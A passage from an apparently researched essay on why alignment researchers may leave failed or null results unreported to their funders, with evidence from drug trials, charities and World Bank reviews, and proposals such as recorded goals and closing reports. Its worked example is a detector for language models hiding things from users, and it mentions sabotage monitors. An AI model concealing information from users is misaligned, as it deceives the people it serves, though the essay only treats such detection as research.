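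The published trials overstated the drugs' benefit, and adding the missing data lowered it from 0.41 to 0.31 standard deviations, or by 24 percent. The reduction for NIH-funded psychotherapy was 25 percent. The similarity is striking because, as *Is there an excess of significant findings in published studies of psychotherapy* points out, the drug industry's commercial motive would not seem to apply to psychotherapy. But Turner and colleagues corrected the drug estimate for misleading papers as well as missing ones, while Driessen and colleagues could only add the missing trials, so their estimate of psychotherapy's benefit may still be too high.

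Studies that compare how often trials with different funders reach publication give an uneven picture:

| Source | Trials | Published, industry funding | Published, other funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driessen and colleagues | Depression treatments | 69% of 74 | 76% of 55 (NIH) |
| *Trial Publication after Registration in ClinicalTrials.Gov* | Random sample of registered trials | 40% of 357 | 41% of 74 (NIH); 56% of 198 (neither companies nor governments) |
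| *Non-publication of large randomized clinical trials* | Large registered trials | 68% of 468 | 82% of 117 |

The NIH reported its trials about as well as industry, or slightly better, in the two studies that count its trials separately. In the random sample, funders that were neither companies nor governments did clearly better than industry, and so did the large trials without industry money. The method of counting can affect the measured reporting rate more than the funder does. *Getting our house in order*, an Oxford audit, cites a review of 22 groups of registered trials in which the share that reached publication ranged from 13 to 90 percent.

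Industry's influence is easier to see in the conclusions of published papers. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on the subject for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27 percent more likely than other studies to report that the product worked, and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Standard measures of trial quality did not explain the difference. A company can get a favorable result without hiding anything, for example by comparing its drug with a low dose of a competitor's.

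Most alignment funders are closer to the NIH than to a drug company. A null result may contradict their beliefs, but they sell no product that depends on it. Much of the industry evidence therefore doesn't apply to them, and the TESS and NIH studies are a better guide. Based on those studies, we should expect many null results to go unreported even if Coefficient Giving's grantees have nothing to fear from their funder.

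### Promises made before the work starts

Grantees who promise too much have more to explain when a project disappoints. Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed 50 academics in Britain and Australia about the statements of expected impact that public funders required in grant applications. Many said that they or their colleagues exaggerated. Some said everyone in the system knew the statements were fictions, and thought they couldn't win grants without exaggerating.

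The interviews don't show how common exaggeration is, because the sample was small and came from two countries whose funders asked for such statements. But these academics were applying to panels, often while receiving a university salary, so applicants can feel the pressure that Coordinal's founder described without depending on one private funder.

Exaggerated promises also make it hard to judge results against plans. If a laboratory tells its funder that a monitor may halve the risk of sabotage, and the monitor improves detection by 5 percent, an outsider might call the project a failure. The laboratory and the funder might call it a success, because both had discounted the promise. CIHR's reviewers avoided this problem by comparing measurements, which are harder to inflate than forecasts.

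Funders can influence what researchers do with their results. *The state of null results*, a Springer Nature survey, covered about 11,000 researchers. Fifty-five percent didn't know of any support from their funder or institution for sharing null results. Those who knew of such support shared more null results, but they may have looked for it because they already wanted to share, so the survey doesn't prove that support causes openness. Twenty percent reported harm from sharing, such as damage to their career prospects, while others reported benefits such as new collaborations.

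### What charities tell foundations

Charities depend on foundations much as independent alignment laboratories do, and often only the foundation sees their reports. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American nonprofit, surveys grantees on behalf of the foundations that fund them. It routinely asks them how comfortable they would feel approaching the foundation if a problem arose. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer for a typical foundation is around 6.

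Taken at face value, this contradicts the fear argument, and it deserves some weight because the center keeps individual answers confidential and has asked the question for many foundations. But a grantee may be comfortable reporting that a manager has resigned and much less so reporting that its program has no effect. Most respondents are also current grantees, so the survey probably misses those who lost funding after an awkward admission. Grantees who depend heavily on the foundation may worry that it could recognize their answers, as the former funder quoted earlier thought they would.

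The center also reported in 2016 that foundations themselves were fairly open about their goals and how they chose grants, but much less open about what hadn't worked. Coefficient Giving fits this pattern only partly, since it has named areas of work that disappointed it but not the grants that failed.

A foundation that never asks about problems will hear less about them. Open Road Alliance, a philanthropy that funds projects facing unexpected problems, surveyed funders and nonprofits in 2015. About three quarters of the funders didn't ask applicants what might go wrong. A charity that isn't asked may conclude that the funder expects no problems, and then hesitate to report one. Coefficient Giving's investigators do ask about difficulties, which should make a null result easier to report, at least for grantees who receive a check-in.

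These surveys measure attitudes and procedures. None compares what charities told a foundation with what actually happened, as CIHR did with its trials, so they can't show how much charities leave out.

### When someone else checks the ratings

The World Bank can compare its staff's ratings of their own projects with independent ratings. When a project ends, the staff who managed it write a completion report and rate the outcome on a six-point scale from highly unsatisfactory to highly satisfactory. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), which reports to the Bank's board rather than its management, then reviews the report and gives its own rating. The staff's ratings are higher on average.

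Some of the difference is honest disagreement. Staff and reviewers can weigh the same evidence differently, and staff who spent six years on a road project know about obstacles that a reviewer may not consider. Staff also know in advance that someone will check their ratings, and they might rate their projects even more generously without the review.

The difference may also understate how much staff leave out, because IEG's reviewers often work from the completion report without visiting the project and may never discover a failure that the report omits. IEG's *Behind the Mirror* (2016), a study of how the Bank evaluates itself, concluded that the system was better at producing ratings than at helping people learn, and that staff had too little incentive to be candid. Staff who expect the reviewer to lower their rating have a reason to write defensively.

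In alignment funding, the closest counterpart to the Bank's project staff may be the grant investigator. A failed grant reflects on the judgment of the investigator who recommended it as well as on the grantee, so both may prefer the more generous interpretation of the last two years when the investigator writes the case for renewal. The people who approve the grant may therefore hear a milder version, even if the grantee told the investigator everything. No outside body routinely rates completed alignment grants, so nobody can measure how much milder it is.

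### Applying this to alignment research

The TESS studies from 2002 to 2012 suggest roughly how many null results in alignment would go unreported even if researchers did not fear their funders. Researchers never wrote up 65 percent of the null results from those studies, and more than half of those who explained why thought no journal would want the paper.

This reason should matter less in alignment, where researchers can publish a short account on a forum in a few days and colleagues will read it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported its negative results on sparse autoencoders that way. If easy publication removed the journal problem completely, and the 26 TESS authors who replied were typical, 11 of every 26 unwritten null results would stay unwritten, or about 28 percent of all null results (0.65 × 11 / 26). If alignment researchers left many more than 28 percent unreported,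 there would be another cause, such as fear of a funder, embarrassment or lack of time. The estimate is crude. It ignores the improvement among later TESS authors, which would lower the figure, and journals still matter to alignment researchers who want university jobs or conference papers.

Nobody can yet compare alignment with this benchmark, mainly because no register of funded projects records their planned outcomes. TESS pays for one experiment at a time, and NIH-funded scientists cite a grant number in their papers, so outsiders can match money to results. But a large alignment grant often pays for an organization's work over several years, so an outsider can't tell which projects it was meant to support. Researchers could attempt a partial comparison using the pages Coefficient Giving published on most grants until mid-2025, at least for grants with a narrow purpose, such as a single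 experiment or a researcher's one-year project.

The number of projects would limit what such a study could establish. Driessen and colleagues had 55 trials, and the uncertainty around their 24 percent estimate ran from 13 to 37 percent. If someone traced 50 alignment projects, half from laboratories that depend heavily on Coefficient Giving and half from laboratories that don't, chance could explain any difference in reporting rates smaller than about 28 percentage points. The study probably wouldn't detect a smaller effect of dependence, which could still matter a great deal to readers.

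TESS and NIH scientists also differ from alignment grantees in what they stand to lose. Most have a university post, and those who need another NIH grant are judged by reviewers who see their publications, so not publishing can hurt their chances. An independent alignment researcher may have no other employer and, like Redwood in Omega's account, may not need to publish to convince a funder. These differences could make silence about failed work more common than in the studies above, but none of those studies tests this.

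The evidence on industry sponsorship may become more relevant as the funders change. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns a large stake in OpenAI. If the foundation pays a laboratory to test a safety method that OpenAI uses in its products, a null result could hurt the company whose shares make up most of the foundation's wealth. The foundation might handle such results scrupulously, and public funders have a poor record of their own. Researchers could find out by comparing its grantees' reports with those of Coefficient Giving's grantees, but only once the foundation publishes a list of the projects it has funded.

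## Arrangements meant to make reports more candid

Funders could cheaply publish what each team they fund set out to find, so that the public could notice when a result never appeared. Several other arrangements might make grantees more willing to report how the work turned out. These arrangements address different reasons for not reporting. A researcher may fear losing the next grant, gain nothing by reporting, have no paid time to write, or know of nowhere that would publish the result. Hardly anyone has tested these arrangements on alignment researchers, so most of the evidence comes from psychology, charities and small grant programs.

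### Recorded goals and a closing report

Before the grant is paid, the grantee and the funder write down what the project should find and what result would count as failure. The funder posts this online with an end date. When the grant ends, the grantee adds a page or two covering each goal in order. This takes little time, and a report that is months overdue is itself a warning sign.

Some foundations already ask grantees to report challenges. The Sloan Foundation's report template (2025) has headings for goals and metrics, key changes and challenges, ahead of the list of publications. The Sprout Fund's *Reporting on Successes & Challenges* recommends a template that mirrors the application, so that grantees know from the start what they will have to report.

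Among alignment funders, Manifund comes closest to such an arrangement, because it publishes a proposal and its final report on the same page. On the closing form, Manifund asks for results, major changes from the proposal and a breakdown of spending, but not whether the project met its goals. Recipients need Manifund's written approval before they make a substantive change. Under a 2026 version of the grant agreement, though, the grant runs until the recipient marks the project complete, so readers can't tell whether a report is late.

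Three of Manifund's grants for interpretability work ended with very different reports. In *Exploring novel research directions in prosaic AI alignment*, the researcher Lawrence Chan asked for about $30,000 for three months of work, mostly on adversarial training. He wrote that he would consider the effort a failure without at least two literature reviews, a blog post and a toy problem with preliminary results. In his report, he explained that other groups had taken up much of the adversarial training work he had planned, so he completed two projects on the theory of interpretability instead. He also volunteered that he didn't expect one of his new methods, formal proofs about a model's behavior, to work on the largest models. He didn't say whether the work had failed by his original standard, but he did explain what he dropped and why.

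A doctoral student's update on the Manifund project *Discovering latent goals (mechanistic interpretability PhD salary)* is equally frank about the outcome but much less detailed. The student had hoped to find how language models represent goals, but reported that this "turned out to be out of reach" without describing which methods failed. The final report, filed some months later, adds only that the student had meant the update to be the last one and that all the money went on salary. Manifund donors had given just $1,590, so a longer report would have been a lot to ask.

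The grant for developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a model during training, was more ambitious. Its applicants expected to gather enough evidence in six months to confirm that the research program was viable. In their closing report, they call the project "a major success" and go through the original points, but admit that the work still had to make direct contact with alignment. Of the three reports, only this one, which announces a success, checks its results against the stated goals. Three grants can't establish a pattern, but a form that asked about each goal would no longer let grantees choose whether to make that comparison.

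A platform that needs donors also has a reason to prefer good news. Notes from interviews about Manifund's design include suggestions to put its most compelling stories up front and nudge grantees to highlight their impact.

The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a small grants program and publishes follow-ups written by its grantees. In its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, a grantee promoting climate policy in American states first describes the difficulties the whole movement has faced, then the project's successes. The account may be fair, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the disappointment was due to the project itself. Some earlier updates included scores out of ten, such as 5 for a project on tutoring software, which at least let readers compare grants.

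### Money for writing up

Nine of the 26 TESS researchers who explained why they hadn't written up a null result had moved on to other projects. Money reserved for writing might have led some of them to write up their results. Under this arrangement, the funder sets aside a fixed amount that the grantee can spend only on a public account of the results, good or bad. Nobody seems to have measured whether this works.

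A team whose experiments are going badly will be tempted to spend the reserve on another attempt, so the funder may need to hold back part of the money. According to *What happens during your grant?*, the Ontario Trillium Foundation does this with ordinary grants and releases the held-back funds after its staff approve the final report. The Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, releases the second payment of a two-year grant after it approves the interim reports.

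Paying grantees once a report is approved gets reports written, but it gives grantees a reason to please whoever approves them. Under the Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions*, for example, a satisfactory report must show meaningful progress against the agreed targets. A grantee that hasn't made such progress should explain why and describe the adjustments it is making "to get back on track." The explanation is useful, but a team can't get back on track if it has learned that its method can't work. A funder that wants candor would do better to pay as soon as the report is public, provided that it covers every recorded goal.

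### Journals and other venues

In a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods to a journal before anyone knows the results. Reviewers criticize the plan while the researchers can still change it. If the editors approve it, they promise to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. This can give failed work a place to be published and remove much of the reward for positive findings.

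*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis 96 percent of the time, and the registered reports 44 percent. The format probably didn't cause the whole difference. More than half of the registered reports were attempts to repeat earlier studies, and people may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt. But even the registered reports that were original studies supported their first hypothesis only about half the time. The 44 percent is also close to the 41 percent of TESS studies with strong results, and TESS knew about every study it ran.

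Funders can coordinate their grant decisions with a journal's publication decisions. The Children's Tumor Foundation arranged with the journal PLOS ONE for applicants to use one plan to apply for both a grant and the journal's advance acceptance. Grantees then know before they start the work that a null result will not prevent publication.

Registered reports suit experiments with a fixed plan, and much alignment work doesn't have one. Chan changed direction within months, for good reasons. If a team waits two months for its plan to be reviewed, a newer model may replace the one it meant to study. Authors can still withdraw after they see their results, although readers can tell that they did if the journal publishes the accepted plan.

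The editors of the Alignment Journal, which began inviting submissions in September 2026, want more negative results, though they haven't announced any plan to accept studies in advance. Their examples are impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can state. But the journal's scope leaves out much failed engineering work. The editors will decline without review interpretability results that lack a formal claim about what such findings can establish, and new training techniques judged mainly by performance. The imaginary monitor that caught no more sabotage than a keyword filter would probably not qualify unless its makers could draw a general lesson from it.

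The Alignment Journal's second abstracts could help against overly favorable papers. For each accepted paper, a reviewer writes an additional abstract that covers weaknesses and caveats as well as strengths. In a trial at a 2025 conference, the organizers saw very little of the conflict between reviewers and authors that they had worried about. The journal intends to pay reviewers and considers an average of about $3,000 a paper reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Authors who can't accept the reviewer's wording may withdraw the paper, and the journal then publishes nothing. Every submission must already be online as a preprint, so a withdrawn paper would stay online without the reviewer's warnings.

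The journal's first year of funding comes from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It doesn't depend directly on Coefficient Giving, but its reviewers may be judging work that their own funders paid for.

Special venues for null results have a mixed history. The *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine* opened in 2002 and closed in 2017, when its publisher judged that ordinary journals had become willing to take such papers. A symposium can serve the same purpose for a limited time. *Null Results (active Call for Papers)*, from the public administration journal JBPA, invited old unpublished papers, with a deadline of July 2026. It suggested statistical methods for showing that an effect is small rather than merely undetected, which can make an ambiguous null result convincing.

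Alignment researchers have less need of special venues, because they can post a null result on a forum.

### Longer grants and exit grants

Multi-year grants make it less risky for researchers to admit failed work, because the next renewal decision is further away. If a researcher grew cautious during the nine months before each decision, they would have 3 months in 12 to speak freely on one-year grants and 27 in 36 on three-year grants. The Howard Hughes study couldn't show whether the long appointments it examined had this effect.

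However, long grants lock up money that a funder may want for better projects, and a team can use the extra years to postpone bad news. If the funder also checks in less often, it may hear about a failure later than under a short grant.

An exit grant, such as the final year of funding that Coefficient Giving often gives farm animal groups, goes to a grantee that the funder has decided to stop supporting. The grantee can no longer lose a renewal from that funder by admitting failure, so this is a good time to ask for a public account of its work. Coordinal's founder wrote one without an exit grant. But a laboratory that has just lost its main funder is also trying to impress new ones, who may not know why it is looking for money. The funder could make a modest part of the exit grant conditional on the report. It would have to do this for every departing grantee, or other funders would take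 the request as a sign of failure.

### Prizes and anonymous surveys

After Levine wrote in 2018 about how hard it is to get honest criticism from grantees, a reader named Ben proposed that Open Philanthropy give a prize to the grantees who had most changed its mind about something important. Each would receive a small but more than symbolic sum, and a public page would list the awards so that new applicants could see that the funder had rewarded people for telling it about its mistakes. Open Philanthropy replied that it would keep the idea in mind, but that such rewards could take a fair amount of work to get right and that it was often looking for smaller comments on how its processes affected grantees.

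Ben's prize was for correcting the funder. A prize for the most useful account of one's own failed project might be easier to judge, since other researchers could vote on which report saved them the most time. It would add a reward where there is now almost none, but it would do little about fear. If 30 teams compete for three prizes of $20,000, an average entry is worth $2,000, which may pay for a few days of writing. That is far less than the $64,800 expected loss from an admission in the earlier example of a nonprofit with one main funder. Prizes also attract skilled writers, and Ben foresaw that grantees might start producing the kind of feedback that wins.

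Anonymous surveys can show a funder how afraid its grantees are. Open Philanthropy said in 2018 that it periodically surveyed grantees using its own questions, and that the survey allowed or required anonymity. Some foundations publish the results of outside surveys. For example, the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Key Findings and Recommendations from the Trump Foundation 2018 Grantee Perception Report* (2018) compares grantees' ratings of an Israeli education funder with ratings from grantees of more than 300 foundations, which makes the scores easier to interpret.

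A survey can't collect accounts of failed projects without identifying the teams, but it could count them. In a method survey researchers use for embarrassing questions, each grantee secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise truthfully answers a question such as "Has worry about us kept you from publishing a failed result?" Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" was due to the coin. If 62 of 100 grantees answer "yes", about 50 did so because of the coin, so about 12 of the other 50, or 24 percent, have withheld a failed result out of worry. With only 100 grantees, the true figure could plausibly be from about 5 to 43 percent, so small funders would have to run the survey together.

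### Outside evaluators

An outsider can also check what came of a funder's old grants. Nuño Sempere (2021) did this for two grant rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, when the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. The grants covered alignment research and much else, including educational videos and a community center in Moscow.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
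| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

The six obscure grants matter most here. At least 11 of the 23 grants (48 percent) met expectations, and the figure would be 74 percent if all six obscure ones did too. The obscure grants were also larger, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000 for the rest. Sempere was at first inclined to think that projects with no trace online had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he found work that was unpublished or merely hard to find. He could have learned this from one-page closing reports, without the follow-up.

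Sempere kept the grant-by-grant version private and showed it to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He feared that a public verdict would distress people who had taken reasonable risks, and that his own errors could do them disproportionate harm, since he had relied mainly on short web searches. He also left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. They were worth $195,000, nearly a fifth of the money in both rounds. In a field this small, many of the people able to evaluate a project will know the person who ran it.

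An evaluator can find failures without anyone's cooperation, so this arrangement depends less than the others on grantees having the courage to report them. But Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor any large donor had already done such a review, and a funder that pays for one can decide whether to repeat it.

### Funders and charities that publish their own failures

Open Philanthropy once expected to review every grant in depth and publish the reviews. Davis (2018) explained in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* that it had changed its mind because the outcome of any one risky grant reveals little. If a grant with a 50 percent chance of working fails, that need not change anyone's views. Staff would instead hold light check-ins and publish when a lesson was unusually clear. At renewal, they would score the predictions they had made when they recommended the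 grant.

The post describes one clear disappointment, a program called Protect the People that helped 58 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States, against a goal of 150. Open Philanthropy didn't renew the grant, largely for this reason. A footnote adds that two participating farms obtained 59 more visas after the grant ended, so the funder may have stopped too early, or its support may no longer have been needed. Grantees can learn more from this account than from a general promise to tolerate failure, because it shows what the funder did and why. Publishing it also carries a risk, since the funder may be wrong and the grantee is named.

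Publishing the prediction scores would avoid that problem. Coefficient Giving could report, for instance, that its AI staff had given each of 40 goals a 70 percent chance of being met and that grantees had met 22 of them. This would show that the staff had been too optimistic without embarrassing any laboratory, but outsiders wouldn't learn which methods had failed.

The Hewlett Foundation chose fuller disclosure in 2007 when it published *Hard Lessons about Philanthropy and Community Change*, an outside account of its program in three poor Bay Area neighborhoods. The program had cost about $20 million and fallen well short of its aims. Hewlett had its own endowment, so its staff risked less from the embarrassment than the community groups did.

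Engineers Without Borders Canada, a development charity that depends on donors, started an annual failure report in 2008. Staff and volunteers wrote short essays under their own names about mistakes in planning, hiring and working with local partners. In 2011 the charity opened a website, Admitting Failure, where other organizations could post theirs. The idea got a lot of press attention, and Ashley Good, who led the work, went on to found Fail Forward, a consultancy that helps organizations learn from failure. But charities never routinely reported failures on the website. Much of the effort went into talks and workshops instead, which staff can attend without publishing anything.

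The reports show that a charity can admit mistakes year after year and survive. They are weaker evidence that it was fully candid, because it chose which failures to include, and the easiest to write about are small ones the writer has already learned from. Without a list of the charity's projects, readers couldn't see what it had left out.

### More funders who judge separately

When several funders judge independently, a refusal from any one of them does less harm. Some funders have made grants partly for this reason. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers wrote in *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) that they wanted to help Ought, an alignment nonprofit, broaden its support, since almost all its money came from two sources.

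Splitting the money among more people doesn't guarantee that they will judge separately. Manifund gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who often explain their choices in public, as they did in the comments on Chan's proposal. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had heard about the project from someone he trusted. Another donor completed the funding after reading endorsements from Hubinger and Neel Nanda. A third held off on looking into it because he expected other regrantors to fund it. They may all have been right about Chan, but their opinions weren't independent. Funders could reduce their influence on one another by sharing grantees' closing reports but keeping their verdicts private until each had decided.

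### One grant with recorded goals

Suppose two researchers receive $300,000 for 18 months to build a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags conversations in which the model is hiding something from the user. Each researcher costs $7,500 a month. The budget allots $255,000 to 17 months of research, $30,000 to computing, and $15,000 to a final month of writing. The funder holds back $5,000 of the writing money until the report is online. The public grant page lists three goals and the report's due date.

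The detector fails when the team tests it on 400 conversations with concealment, after setting it to raise a false alarm in 1 percent of ordinary conversations.

| Recorded goal | Result | What a vague account could truthfully claim |
|---|---|---|
| Catch 80% of concealment | 244 of 400 (61%) | "Detects most concealment" |
| Beat a linear probe by 5 points | The probe caught 272 of 400 (68%) | Nothing about the probe |
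| Work on a second model without retraining | 88 of 400 (22%) | "First tests on other models" |

Without the arrangement, an outsider would see a database entry with the team's name, the grant amount and a line about interpretability. If the team published nothing, the outsider would have to guess whether the grant had succeeded, and might guess wrong, as Sempere nearly did. If the team published the vague account, the outsider would probably think it had succeeded.

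From the closing report, other teams would learn that the simpler probe did better than the detector. Allowing for the margin of error, the detector was between 0 and 14 points worse, which rules out the 5-point gain the team had hoped for. Under "key changes," the team would record that in month 11 it spent $12,000 of its computing budget on a larger version of the detector, which performed no better. A group planning the same step could skip it. The report is worth writing if it saves other teams two months of one researcher's time.

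An outsider still couldn't tell from the report whether a more skilled team would have succeeded, or whether the funder minded. They could learn something about the funder's attitude only from its next decision, and even if no grant followed, the team might have stopped asking for money.

### The cost to small teams

A closing report uses up a larger share of a small grant. If it takes one person a week to write, it uses about 0.6 percent of the $300,000 grant, but nearly 4 percent of the funding of an independent researcher with $40,000 for six months. A four-person laboratory with four funders might have to write four reports on different templates, so funders who wanted reports would need to agree on one template. They could also exempt very small grants. Sprout suggests matching the report to the size of the grant and letting grantees answer the questions aloud, in person or by phone.

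Grantees may also treat the exercise as a formality. They could set goals they can't miss. Chan's test for failure, for example, counted reviews and posts rather than findings, so he could have passed it even if every idea had failed. Under "challenges", they could write that hiring took longer than expected. Language models can fill in a template from a few notes, so a polished report doesn't show that anyone thought about what went wrong. Independent researchers already write compliance reports that the people deciding on their next grant typically never see, so they would have reason to expect the same of a new form.

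Occasional checks might help. OTF audits a random sample of its grants for compliance, sometimes after they have closed. An alignment funder could have a specialist compare a sample of closing reports with the laboratories' own records. It might have to check quite a few, because in the earlier example a grantee did better to admit failure only if the chance of discovery was above one in three. A funder short of staff could hardly check a third of its grants this closely, so it would do better to reduce how much admitting failure hurts a grantee's chances of renewal.
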